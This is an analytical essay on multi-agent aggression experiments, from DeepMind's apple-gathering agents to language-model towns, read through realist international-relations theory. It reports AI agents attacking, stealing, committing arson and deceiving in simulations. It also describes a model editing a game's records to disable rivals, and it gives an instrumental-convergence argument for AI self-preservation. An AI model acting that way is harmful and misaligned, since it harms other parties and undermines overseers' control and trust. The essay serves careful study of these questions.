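# What toy multi-agent aggression results can and cannot show about conflict among future AI systems

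## The realist argument and the step from a game to a forecast

In multi-agent aggression experiments, researchers let several artificial agents interact in a simplified game or simulated world and record how often the agents attack, rob or remove one another. In 2017, agents built at the AI company DeepMind learned to shoot each other with a beam while gathering apples, and in 2026 researchers counted thefts and killings in simulated towns inhabited by language models. Headlines have presented such results as a warning about how powerful AI systems will treat one another. People who draw that inference usually rely, knowingly or not, on realism, the family of theories in international relations that traces conflict and the pursuit of power to anarchy and the need to survive. Judging the inference requires knowing what realists claim and how far one can generalize from a small game to the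 real world.

### Anarchy and five assumptions

In this literature, anarchy means the absence of any authority able to enforce agreements or protect the parties. It does not mean disorder. Two countries that have traded peacefully for a century still live in anarchy, since neither has a police force to call if the other attacks.

The political scientist John Mearsheimer derives competition for power from five assumptions, which he listed in the interview *Conversations in International Relations* (2006): the international system is anarchic; every great power has some ability to attack; no state can be certain what another intends; states seek to survive; and great powers calculate strategically. He does not assume that states are greedy or cruel. Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the generation after the Second World War, attributed the struggle for power to a natural human urge to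 dominate. *Mearsheimer's World* (Snyder, 2002) explains that Mearsheimer rejects this view and attributes the struggle to the structure of the international system.

The derivation starts, roughly, with a state whose well-armed neighbour can harm it and may want to, if not this year then under some later government. Nobody has a duty to come to the state's rescue. The state wants to survive and can think ahead, so it looks for protection that it controls, and the surest protection is to be stronger than the neighbour. The neighbour reasons the same way. Removing any one assumption weakens the argument. For example, a dependable police force would make self-help unnecessary, and a state that nobody could hurt would have little reason to arm.

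The realist argument implies rivalry, which is not the same as war. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, still calls great-power competition endemic to the modern system. But according to India's World's summary, the historical record in that article includes nine great-power wars between 1800 and 1945, followed by a Cold War in which the United States and the Soviet Union competed intensely but never fought each other directly.

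The theory's assumption that states calculate strategically limits which experiments can support it. In the interview, Mearsheimer accepted that whenever a state acts foolishly, the case counts against his theory. By the same standard, a violent game does not support the theory if the agents fire at random or because they have not yet learned what firing does.

### How much power is enough

Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* revived realism in 1979, started from two of the same assumptions, anarchy and the wish to survive, but reached a milder conclusion. His theory, defensive realism, holds that a state that seeks too much power provokes others into allying against it, so a sensible state seeks only enough to be secure. Mearsheimer's version, offensive realism, holds that states should take as much power as they can without unacceptable losses, ideally until they have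 no rival left in their region, because nobody can know how much they will need in twenty years.

Snyder explains why Waltz and Mearsheimer disagree so much despite their similar premises. He argues that aggression follows from Mearsheimer's five assumptions only if states also value security so highly that a little more is nearly always worth what they must give up for it. Mearsheimer leaves this sixth assumption unstated. His states maximise security, while Waltz's settle for a satisfactory level. If Snyder is right, a group of AI systems could meet all five conditions and still live peacefully, depending on how much each would give up for a little more safety, which anarchy does not determine.

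Defensive realists put more weight on the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defines it as the situation in which many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone but burglars, but the navy Britain needed between the wars to protect its shipping lanes could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever the British intended. Two states that both want only to keep what they have can arm against each other in this way and end up worse off. Snyder notes that the dilemma is hard to reconcile with offensive realism, because if every great power is looking for a chance to expand, states are right to fear each other.

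Jervis asks, "why are we not all dead?" and answers with a set of conditions that vary from case to case. One is how vulnerable a state is. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island, could wait to see what a troublemaker on the Continent would do, while Austria, with strong powers on every side, could not safely wait and meddled in its neighbours' affairs. Another is whether attacking is easier than defending. Jervis argues that when defence has a large enough advantage, aggression becomes almost impossible and anarchy hardly matters. It also helps if defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, if each side can inspect the other, and if the parties can break one large bargain into many small ones, so that a single betrayal does little harm.

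This branch of realism is more useful to experimenters because they can vary Jervis's conditions in a game and use his argument to predict whether aggression should rise or fall.

### From states to AI systems

Some writers on AI safety have applied this argument to AI systems. The clearest case is the textbook by Hendrycks (2024), *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. One review question on the book's website (AI Safety Book, *Alignment*) is about which assumption of structural realism could apply to AI systems. The sample answer is that AI systems, like states, could aim to preserve themselves where no higher authority is sure to protect them. In full, the argument is that AI systems will face the same pressure as states to arm, strike first and expand if they can harm one another, cannot read one another's intentions and have nobody to appeal to.

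*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) supports the assumption that AI systems will try to survive with the usual argument, known as instrumental convergence, which goes back to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. A system cannot finish its task after someone switches it off, so staying active is useful for almost any task, whether or not the system has feelings about its own existence. This is a reasonable basis for the assumption, but a weaker one than there is for states. An agent that values staying active only as a means has no reason to fight for it if a copy or a successor will complete the task just as well.

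The realist argument also has problems when applied to states. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, argues that offensive and defensive realists are both wrong to assume that states pursue security, since a state can follow many different policies and still survive. Similarly, an AI system that has survived so far need not seek security.

One cannot assume anarchy either. A company that runs two agents on its own servers has authority over both and can stop either. If the agents belong to different companies in the same country, courts have authority over their owners. The realist picture fits best where the systems answer to rival governments, or to nobody. Waltz, defending his theory in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, concedes that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it contemplated have changed. Whether AI systems will meet realism's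 conditions depends on law and engineering as much as on the systems themselves.

### The games and the players

Nearly all the experiments rest on a social dilemma, where each party gains by exploiting or guarding against the other, but both do better if both cooperate. Game theorists describe it with four payoffs. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives three classic examples, which use the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 in different orders. The table lists what one player receives.

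| Game | Both cooperate | Defect against a cooperator | Both defect | Cooperate with a defector | Motive for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Greed and fear |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Greed |

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does, scoring 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who follow that reasoning get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. In the Stag Hunt, which Jervis takes from Rousseau, hunters who work together catch a stag, but if one runs after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone prefers mutual cooperation, and the only reason to defect is doubt about whether the others will cooperate.

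The payoffs determine how much doubt a hunter can have before defecting becomes the better choice. Let *p* be the probability that the other hunter cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 4*p* on average, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so cooperating is better when *p* is above one half. Now suppose the hunter is vulnerable, so that trusting a defector yields −10 instead of 0. Cooperating is then worth 4*p* − 10(1 − *p*), and it is better only when *p* exceeds eleven twelfths, about 92 percent. The threshold rises even though the hunters are no greedier. This illustrates Jervis's point about Austria, and it is why a realist looks first at what an agent loses when it guesses wrong.

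Two kinds of player appear in the experiments. The first kind learns by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. The agent starts out acting almost at random. For each situation and action it keeps an estimate of the reward to come, and in the version that Leibo and colleagues used, each experience shifts the estimate as follows:

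new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

Here α sets the size of the correction, and γ is the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 given to a reward one step later relative to one now. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the agent receives a reward of 1, the estimated value of the next situation is 3, γ is 0.99 and α is 0.1. The term in brackets is then 1.97, and the estimate rises to about 2.2. After millions of these corrections, the agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Leibo and colleagues stress that their agents do not reason about each other's learning. Each treats the other as part of the environment, so it can learn to shoot without any belief about what its rival intends.

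A language-model agent is a language model that is told the state of a game or simulated world and chooses actions in it. It usually does not learn from reward during the game. Its behaviour comes from its training on text, the developer's further training, and the wording of the instructions. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Sonnet and Gemini play a security dilemma. In each period an agent chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The instructions ranked the outcomes as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a one-sided attack best and one-sided restraint worst. With two agents who did not know how long the game would last, 65 percent of 80 games ended in an attack. The figure was 81.3 percent with three agents, 100 percent with two agents who knew there were exactly ten periods, and 42.5 percent with two agents who could send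 each other public messages.

### Four claims of rising strength

Someone who reads those percentages might take them to support any of four claims:

1. Attack can arise in this game.
2. A named condition raises the rate of attack in this game.
3. The same cause would operate among capable agents.
4. Future AI systems will fight.

Showing that agents can attack is an existence result, a finding that a behaviour can occur in at least one stated setup. It requires only a clear record, one or two repeats, and some assurance that the action labelled "attack" works as an attack. Such a result can refute the claim that these agents never attack unless ordered to. How surprising it is depends on the rules. It is not very surprising that models attacked in Chupilkin's game, because the instructions ranked a successful one-sided attack highest and the game then ended, so no attacker faced retaliation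 afterwards.

The claim about a named condition is a comparative result, a finding that changing one condition raises or lowers a behaviour, whatever its absolute rate. It needs a control group, a change to one thing at a time and enough runs to rule out chance. Chupilkin's design has these, and the main effects hold within each model even though some models were much more warlike than others. The differences between conditions are more robust than the absolute rate of 65 percent, which might change with a different prompt.

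Even so, a comparison can show that a change matters without showing why. Chupilkin interprets the higher war rate with a third agent as a sign of greater uncertainty and a stronger urge to pre-empt. But a third agent also adds another party that might attack. If each agent attacked independently with the same probability, a war rate of 65 percent for two agents would imply about 79 percent for three, even if no agent became more likely to attack. The observed rate was 81.3 percent. This calculation is rough, and it probably overstates the effect of adding another potential attacker, because attacks in the two-agent games coincided more often than they would have if they were independent. The agents' written reasoning did turn toward pre-emption and vulnerability in the three-agent games, which is some evidence for Chupilkin's interpretation. Separating the two explanations would require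 another experiment.

Whether the same cause would operate among capable agents is a question of extrapolation, which philosophers of science have studied for some time. In his 2000 essay *Credible Worlds*, the economist Robert Sugden asked how an invented world can teach anything about a real one. One of his examples was Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, a grid of discs in two colours where each disc moves unless a modest share of its neighbours match it. Sharply divided districts form even though each disc requires only that modest share. Sugden argued that people reason from such a model to real cities by induction, much as they reason from one real city to another, and that the inference is only as good as the model is credible. To be credible, the model must describe a world that could be real, given what is known about how the real one works. Applying this test to the games at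 issue here means asking whether capable systems could plausibly face a choice between attacking and doing nothing, with no option to bargain, hide, build defences or call for help.

Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann drew a further distinction in a 2018 article on understanding with toy models. Toy models based on a well-confirmed theory, such as a Newtonian model of the sun and a single planet, can show how a phenomenon actually comes about, while models without such a theory can show only how it might. A game of AI conflict could be the first kind if realism were as well confirmed as Newtonian mechanics, but realism's two main branches disagree about whether aggression benefits the aggressor. For now, these experiments can show only how conflict might come about.

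Extrapolation may still be possible. In the 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, Daniel Steel described the difficulty as a circle, because we have to study the target to know that a model resembles it, but if we could study the target well enough, we wouldn't need the model. He proposed tracing the mechanism step by step in the model, then comparing model and target only at the steps where they are most likely to differ. Toxicologists did something like this with aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in rats and hardly any in mice. To find out which animal was the better guide to humans without poisoning people, they compared how the three species break the substance down.

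An equivalent analysis of Chupilkin's result would split the supposed cause into three steps, in which the agent notices a third party, raises its estimate of the danger, and concludes that striking first reduces that danger. Researchers could test each step in increasingly capable models. The last step seems the most likely to change as ability increases, because a more capable agent may see alternatives to striking first or better ways to strike. Chupilkin does not claim that the results apply to states, and they apply to future AI systems only if the steps hold in those systems.

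The claim that future AI systems will fight is a forecast, and it needs information that no game contains. Suppose experiments had proved that capable agents in anarchy fight in 80 percent of their encounters. If 2 percent of encounters between deployed systems took place in anarchy, fights of that kind would occur in 1.6 percent of all encounters. If half did, the figure would be 40 percent. Better experiments can improve the 80 percent estimate, but the share of encounters that take place in anarchy depends on who owns the systems, which laws bind the owners, whether humans can switch the systems off, and whether rival governments reach agreements about them.

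## Why DeepMind's apple-gathering agents learned to attack

The apple-gathering experiment is nearly ten years old, and its agents were tiny by current standards. It is still useful because the game is simple enough that we can calculate by hand how much reward an agent gains by attacking, and compare that with what the agents did.

Leibo and colleagues set out to study cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player cooperates or defects in a single choice, whereas a fishing crew that wants to preserve a shared stock has to limit its catch day after day, and can limit it a little or a lot. The researchers therefore built games in which an agent has to learn how to cooperate or defect through a series of moves, as well as which of the two earns more reward. They called these games sequential social dilemmas and tested two, the apple game (Gathering) and a hunting game (Wolfpack).

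### The rules of Gathering

Two agents move around a small grid where apples grow. Collecting an apple earns one point, and a new apple appears in its place after a set number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. An agent hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Neither agent gains or loses points from a hit, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself for a while.

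At every step an agent picked one of eight actions: moving in any of four directions, turning left or right, firing, or standing still. It saw a coloured picture of the squares ahead and to its sides, with itself in blue and its rival in red. A neural network with two layers of 32 units turned the picture into an estimate for each action. Each agent had its own network and corrected it with Q-learning, the update rule given earlier, using a discount factor of 0.99. Training lasted 40 million steps, or 40,000 games of 1,000 steps each. The agents at first acted entirely at random, and the random share of their actions fell steadily to a tenth.

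Since a hit earns no reward, the agents have to discover by accident that hitting a rival is useful. Early in training, about one action in eight is a shot. Occasionally two shots hit, the rival disappears, and the shooter collects more apples than usual until the rival returns. Those apples raise the shooter's estimates of future reward in situations with no rival in view. The update rule passes part of a situation's value back to the action that led to it, so the estimate for firing at a rival rises next, followed by the estimate for turning to face one. With enough repetition, the agent learns to fire when a rival is in front of it.

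Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by beam use, the number of shots an agent fired divided by the time that both agents were in play. This measure ignores whether shots hit, so an agent that aims at its rival scores the same as one that fires equally often into an empty corner. During training, a tenth of actions stay random and one of the eight available actions is a shot, so an agent that had learned never to fire would still do so about once in 80 steps.

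### What made the agents fire more

The main experiment varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed away. Agents fired their beams more when apples were scarce and when removals were long. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed how often agents fired, they almost always fired more.

Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the "conflict cost", but only the agent that gets hit is removed. This helps explain why a higher conflict cost did not deter attacks in the second finding. A longer removal makes a successful attack more valuable to the attacker and more damaging to the victim, and an agent that fires first may avoid removal altogether.

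DeepMind's researchers then tested whether Gathering was a social dilemma. They used agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and agents trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. They matched these against each other in every combination and used the average scores as the four payoffs. When the result was a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which greed and fear are both motives for defecting. Greed is a motive because an agent that removes its rival can take all the apples while the rival is away. Fear is a motive because a peaceful agent facing a shooter never gets time alone with the apples, whereas two shooters tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some.

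Greed and fear here name differences between payoffs, and the agents need not have had anything like either. Leibo told Kahn, in *Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate*, that the agents had no short-term memory and so could not infer anything about each other's intent. An agent without memory cannot tell whether it has just removed a rival or the rival has walked out of view. It cannot hold a grudge, recognise a pattern of restraint or notice that a rival has begun to turn towards it. It has a fixed response to each picture, shaped by what earned reward on average in training.

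The researchers also varied the agents' patience, and more patient agents, those with a higher discount factor, fired more. An attack takes time now and brings apples later, so it is worth more to an agent that gives later apples more weight. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents did not learn to attack, because new apples appeared faster than a single agent could collect them. In repeated games where rivals can retaliate, patience often reduces aggression, as a later section explains.

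Each agent learned from a store of recent steps, and agents that stored a million steps fired less than those that stored 100,000. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience of the rival improves an agent's dodging more than its aim. If so, the amount of violence in such a game depends partly on how well the targets have learned to dodge.

Finally, agents with larger networks fired more than agents with smaller ones. This result attracted the most attention, and it is easier to interpret once we know how much an attack benefits the attacker.

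### What a removal is worth

Suppose a removal lasts 25 steps, as it does in a 2026 version of the game. An agent with discount factor γ values an extra apple on each of the next *T* steps at

1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(*T* − 1) = (1 − γ^*T*) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and *T* = 25, this comes to 22.2. Removing a rival for 25 steps is worth only about 22 steps of extra apples because later apples count for less. If the rival never came back, the sum would approach 1 / (1 − 0.99), so permanent removal is worth at most 100 steps of extra apples, however long the game lasts.

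Against this the agent must set the time it spends turning, approaching and firing, when it could have been picking apples. Let *r* be the number of apples per step it collects with the rival around, and *g* the extra apples per step it collects with the rival away. If the attack takes *k* steps, during which the agent picks nothing, the attack pays when

γ^*k* × (1 − γ^*T*) × *g* > (1 − γ^*k*) × *r*

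The left side is the gain, which starts only after *k* steps, and the right side is what the agent gave up in the meantime. (Both sides leave out the same factor, 1 / (1 − γ).)

In the first case, apples are scarce enough that either agent could collect the whole supply alone, and the two normally split it evenly. Removing the rival doubles the attacker's share, so *g* equals *r*. In a 10-step attack, the attacker gives up about 9.6 steps' worth of normal collecting and gains about 20.1. The table gives the longest attack that still gains more than it loses, for the experiment's discount factor and for a much less patient agent.

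| Discount factor | Length of removal | Worth, in steps of extra apples | Longest attack that still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 25 steps | 22.2 | 19 steps |
| 0.99 | Permanent | 100 | 68 steps |
| 0.9 | 25 steps | 9.3 | 6 steps |
| 0.9 | Permanent | 10 | 6 steps |

If apples are so plentiful that the rival's absence raises the agent's collection by only a tenth, then with a discount factor of 0.99 an attack is worthwhile only if it takes at most two steps. Two hits take at least two shots, so the agent would need to have its rival already lined up. If the agent is already collecting as fast as it can move, the rival's absence adds nothing, so *g* is zero and no attack is worthwhile.

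This matches the experiment on scarcity, removal time and patience, and none of it requires hostility. But the calculation assumes that the rival neither shoots back nor dodges, and it covers only the greedy motive. An agent that removes a rival who shoots also gains 25 steps in which nobody can remove the agent.

The calculation also suggests a second reason why scarcity might raise beam use. When apples are very scarce, agents spend much of their time waiting for the next one, and firing while they wait takes no time away from gathering. Some of the extra shots might therefore have little to do with the value of removing another agent. Beam use alone cannot separate the two explanations, because it does not count hits. But agents also fired more when removals lasted longer, which makes a hit more valuable without reducing the gathering time lost to a shot. Idle time therefore cannot fully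 explain the increase in firing.

### Why larger networks attacked more in one game and cooperated more in the other

In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Leibo and colleagues justify the larger reward by supposing that a lone wolf can bring the prey down but may lose the carcass to scavengers, while two wolves can guard it. Defecting in this game means hunting alone, and the researchers measured it by counting the wolves near the prey at each capture. There is no beam, and a wolf cannot harm its partner.

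The wolves made more joint captures when the bonus for hunting together or the capture distance was larger. Sometimes they met first and hunted as a pair, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited beside it for the other. Patient wolves hunted alone more often and wolves with a larger store of experience did so less often, which matches how patience and experience affected attacks in Gathering. But wolves with larger networks hunted alone less often, whereas agents with larger networks in Gathering attacked more often.

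Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard each behaviour is to learn. A peaceful apple-gatherer can nearly ignore the other agent and walk to the nearest apple. A shooter has to find the rival, face it and hit it twice while it moves. In Wolfpack, running at the prey is easy, but it is harder to track a partner as well and time the capture so that both agents are close. In each game the larger network learned the harder behaviour better, which was attacking in the apple game and cooperating in Wolfpack.

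The removal calculation shows how a larger network could make an agent more aggressive without any change in the rewards or rules. When apples are scarce and two hits remove a rival for 25 steps, an agent whose aim is so poor that it needs 30 steps to land both hits does better to collect apples. If a larger network cuts that to 10 steps, attacking becomes the better choice.

The explanation fits the results, but the researchers proposed it after seeing them and did not test it separately. One test would be to make the beam aim itself, so that shooting is as easy as walking. If difficulty is the cause, the gap between small and large networks should then shrink. Alternatively, larger networks may just be better at finding whatever earns the most, which happened to be attacking in Gathering and joint hunting in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues argue that payoffs alone cannot account for the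 contrast, since both games can contain a Prisoner's Dilemma. But Wolfpack also produced versions of Stag Hunt and Chicken, so the two games' payoffs did not always match.

Whichever explanation is right, the two games together show that bigger networks are not always more aggressive. A later section discusses how capability affects aggression in more recent systems.

### The headlines and the replies

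Most readers heard about the study through headlines such as HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants*. ScienceAlert opened with Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and said that DeepMind's system turns aggressive when it "feels like it's about to lose". The article closed by warning that AI systems with competing interests could end up in "all-out war".

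The phrase "highly aggressive" comes from the paper. Leibo and colleagues used it for behaviour that agents learned when apples were scarce or when a shot agent was out of the game for a long time. The HuffPost headline left out those conditions. ScienceAlert included them but made two other mistakes. It suggested that an agent could be about to lose, but each agent's reward in Gathering depends only on its own apples, and the game doesn't compare scores. It also said the agents turned on each other once apples "began to dwindle", which implies that peaceful agents became aggressive when apples ran short. The researchers actually trained agents separately in worlds with different rates of apple growth, and found that agents trained with scarce apples shot more than agents trained with plentiful ones. This doesn't show what agents trained with plentiful apples would do if the apples ran out.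 They might well go on collecting peacefully, because a trained agent follows habits learned under its own conditions.

Some of the coverage was more careful. In Fortune, *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate* (Morris, 2017) presented the same study as research on teamwork. IFLScience later traced the alarming phrase to the paper and explained that the study was about the evolution of cooperation. ScienceAlert itself reported the Wolfpack result and noted that hits earn no reward. But The Washington Times (October 2018) was still citing the apple game as a reason to find the optimism of DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, "a bit concerning".

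DeepMind's own blog post partly encouraged the alarming reading. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) said that agents able to carry out more complex strategies tag their rivals more often however scarce the apples are. It also compared the trained agents to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational actor of economics. The paper, however, limits its model to the part of cooperation that arises "by habit" rather than through deliberation. A rational actor's attack would be evidence about what works once an agent has thought the situation through, including how its rival will respond. DeepMind's agents had no memory and no model of their rival, so their attacks show only that attacking increased their reward, on average, against the rival they trained with. Leibo's own summary, in a Bloomberg story carried by TechCentral, was that whether agents cooperate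 or compete depends strongly on their environment.

Mike Loukides, a vice president at the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, gave the most dismissive reply. In *Artificial intelligence* (2017), he wrote that we learn "nothing at all" from the experiment. He argued that it is no surprise that an AI fires lasers in a game that allows it, and that nobody should expect a program to invent a moral rule against firing them while it is "only exterminating bits". His advice was "Don't give your AIs guns." The World Economic Forum reprinted the essay as *AI learned to betray others. Here's why that's okay*.

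Loukides has a good case against treating the result as a discovery about the character of AI. The researchers supplied a beam, made it useful and gave the agents no other way to deal with a rival. The fact that some of them learned to fire shows only that agents can learn to attack under these conditions, and it adds little because anyone who had done the calculation above would have expected it.

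The beam was available in every condition, so its availability cannot explain why the agents used it much more in some conditions than in others. Agents that followed the same learning rule under otherwise similar conditions attacked more often when apples were scarcer, when attacks removed rivals for longer, or when the agents were more patient. Loukides himself treats the experiment as evidence about when agents attack, since he writes that DeepMind's research suggests a computer would shoot only as part of an efficient strategy, and never from reflex, fear or fun.

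The result covers two agents, one kind of learner and one small game, and it was easy to guess that scarcity would lead to more attacks. It is still useful to know that trial and error is enough to produce this effect. Nobody told the agents to compete or described the rival as an enemy, and they had no human writing about war and scarcity to imitate. Language models learn from a great deal of such writing, so it is harder to get this kind of evidence from them.

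### Language models in the apple game

In *Cooperation and Exploitation in LLM Policy Synthesis for Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Gallego (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write a short Python program that chooses an agent's moves in Gathering. Ten agents then played the game with that program on a map with about 120 places for apples. Each apple grew back after 25 steps, and two hits removed an agent for 25 steps. After each round the model received its program and the results and wrote a better version, three times in all.

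Gallego compared two kinds of feedback. In one condition, the model saw only the average reward per agent. In the other, it also saw how efficient, equal, sustainable and peaceful the outcome had been, with a definition of each measure. Gallego instructed the model to maximise reward per agent in both conditions.

Some of the programs attacked. When given only reward, the model divided the map into vertical strips, one for each agent, but also wrote several levels of combat rules, including one for chasing opponents that had already been hit. When also given the social measures, it assigned every apple to the agent with the shortest walk to it, and the agents never fired. Both descriptions come from sample programs that Gallego chose to print. The main results cover apples gathered, equality and how long the apples lasted, but not shots fired, so they do not show how much more often one group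 attacked.

If combat did occur, it barely reduced the number of apples Gemini's agents collected. A map with 120 apples that each take 25 steps to grow back can supply at most about 4.8 apples per step. Gemini's agents collected 4.58 per step with feedback on reward alone and 4.59 when the feedback included the social measures. Claude's averaged 3.47 and 3.53. Efficiency in Gathering therefore hardly differed between the two kinds of feedback, even though the printed programs look very different.

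All ten agents ran the same code, and the prompt included this fact, so it is surprising that any of these programs contained combat rules. In the 2017 game, an attacker keeps the apples it gains, and the victim's loss does not affect the attacker's score. When the score is the average over copies of one program, the victim's loss counts as much as the attacker's gain. Suppose two copies share a supply of apples that either could collect alone. If one uses the beam to remove the other for a while, it picks everything itself, so the total does not change and the steps spent aiming are wasted. If there are more apples than one agent can pick, the total falls. Attacking copies of the same program is therefore a mistake. The prompt may have encouraged it by including functions for listing "opponents" and working out which agents the beam would hit, though both feedback conditions used the same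 prompt.

In a follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 act as a researcher that rewrote the prompts, feedback and helper functions for the models writing the agents' programs. For a four-agent version of Gathering, Claude added the advice that agents playing against copies of themselves should never use the beam. The best programs in all four runs divided up the territory and waited beside apples that were about to grow back. They collected about 2.5 apples per step and shared them almost equally. Gallego points out that shared code replaces the dilemma with a coordination problem, so the peace in these games doesn't come from self-interested agents reaching an agreement. The result shows that an AI system can recognise that fighting its own copies is pointless, but it is little evidence of how systems with different owners would behave.

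A purely selfish agent would also have much less reason to attack in a game with ten agents than in the original game with two. When two agents split a supply that one could collect alone, removing one doubles the other's share. With ten agents, the remaining nine divide the missing agent's share, so the attacker collects only a ninth more. Ignoring discounting, a 25-step removal then gains the attacker less than three steps' worth of normal collecting, which barely makes up for the two steps spent shooting.

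The same models can write attacks when asked to. Gallego had Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to cheat in a related game called Cleanup, where apples grow only if agents clean a polluted river. One of the five exploits it found permanently disabled every rival by editing the game's record of how long they had to stay away. The attacker's score rose from 17 to 103 against rivals that never cleaned, but fell from 104 to 103 against rivals that did, because with the cleaners gone the river stayed dirty and the apples stopped growing. An attacker gains little by permanently removing a rival whose work it depends on. The apple game cannot test this because its agents produce nothing for each other.

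The closest recent counterpart to the 2017 setup is *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which puts five agents in an orchard. The language model behind each agent chooses every move, and only its own points count. The eight models tested include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol. An agent can "zap" another, which sends the victim back to a starting point and freezes it for 12 steps, and nobody gains or loses points from a zap. The orchard is harder to manage than the one in Gathering because an eaten apple grows back only if others are still hanging nearby. The models also receive written rules that explain what a zap does and list zapping as one of five things an agent might be doing, whereas the 2017 agents had to find out what it did by firing.

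In a sample record from a game among five copies of GPT-6-Sol, rivals had zapped one agent three times by step 40, and that agent had already set a goal of zapping another agent. The copies do not share a score, so one can gain by attacking another. In a game among five different models, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that one rival was stripping the trees and that zapping it "once or twice did not stop it". That attack looks more like an attempt to protect the orchard than to rob a competitor, and counting zaps would not reveal that difference. The attempt failed, and every team in the study ran out of apples.

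Guo and colleagues recorded current language models attacking in a game of this kind without any reward for a hit. They do not report how often each model zapped, or whether it zapped more in orchards where apples grew back slowly. To learn whether scarcity makes these models attack more, as it did the small networks of 2017, researchers would need to count zaps at different rates of apple growth.

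## What the violence counts in language-model societies record

In spring 2026, Emergence AI, an enterprise AI startup, ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten language-model agents, and logged every punch, theft and fire. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes how the towns worked. Four ran on a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. Every town had the same map, ten characters, jobs and rules, and the same catalogue of more than 120 tools, which are commands an agent can issue, such as walking to the library, sending a message or voting.

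### Staying alive and breaking the law

An agent's energy falls constantly, and its prompt includes a warning in capital letters that it will die at zero. To recharge, it has to go home and spend credits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits. It can earn more by presenting its achievements at regular meetings, where the other agents vote on who deserves a grant. It can also ask for gifts, or steal. An agent dies only if it runs out of energy or the agents vote to remove it. Emergence AI reports one vote in which an agent called Mira cast the deciding ballot for its own removal.

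Three tools count as crimes. A punch damages another agent but cannot kill it. A theft takes all of the victim's credits, up to ten. Arson closes a building for four hours. Theft and arson could contribute to a death, because an agent without credits cannot pay for energy, and one whose home is on fire cannot get in to recharge.

In the prompt, physical violence is criminal and theft is illegal, and each of the three tools has its own warning. The software doesn't prevent agents from using the tools, and Akkil and colleagues describe no automatic penalty. A victim can file a complaint at the police station, and the agents can vote for sanctions, which need 70 percent approval.

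The same prompts also give agents reasons to offend. Besides energy, each agent has a need called Influence. It can restore this by getting proposals passed or writing good blog posts, but also by asserting "social dominance" through physical acts, with punching and intimidating listed first among the examples. The next sentence calls violence criminal, but a punch still directly satisfies one of the agent's needs, unlike a hit in DeepMind's apple game. The prompt describes the arson tool as something to use "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads like an instruction for role-play. Some job descriptions also encourage offending. The conflict mediator's job is to manufacture conflict, with "physical confrontations" among the suggested methods, and the intelligence specialist's instructions include taking what it can. Akkil and colleagues included the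 crime tools deliberately, to confront the agents with moral dilemmas.

### Crime and survival in the five towns

Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, a blog post from May 2026, gives the crime totals. The table adds a rough daily rate over the time each town lasted and the number of deceptions the researchers confirmed against the town's records.

| Town | Crimes | Crimes per day | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed deceptions |
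|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 683 | 46 | 10 | 5 |
| Grok | 183 | 46 | 0, after about four days | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.3 | 0, within seven days | 0 |
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Mixed | 352 (blog) or 237 (paper) | 23 or 16 | 3 | 12 |

Gemini's town had nearly four times as many crimes as Grok's, but it also lasted nearly four times as long, so the daily rates were about equal. Crimes made up 5.3 percent of the actions Gemini's agents took and 4.6 percent of those Grok's agents took.

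GPT-5-mini's low total is weak evidence of restraint, because its agents hardly did anything. They cast no votes, and they all died because they failed to take the actions needed to survive. Akkil and colleagues put the agents' crime rate at 0.4 percent of actions. If that figure rests on the same two crimes, the agents together performed only about 500 actions in a week. By the same calculation, Grok's agents performed about 4,000 in four days.

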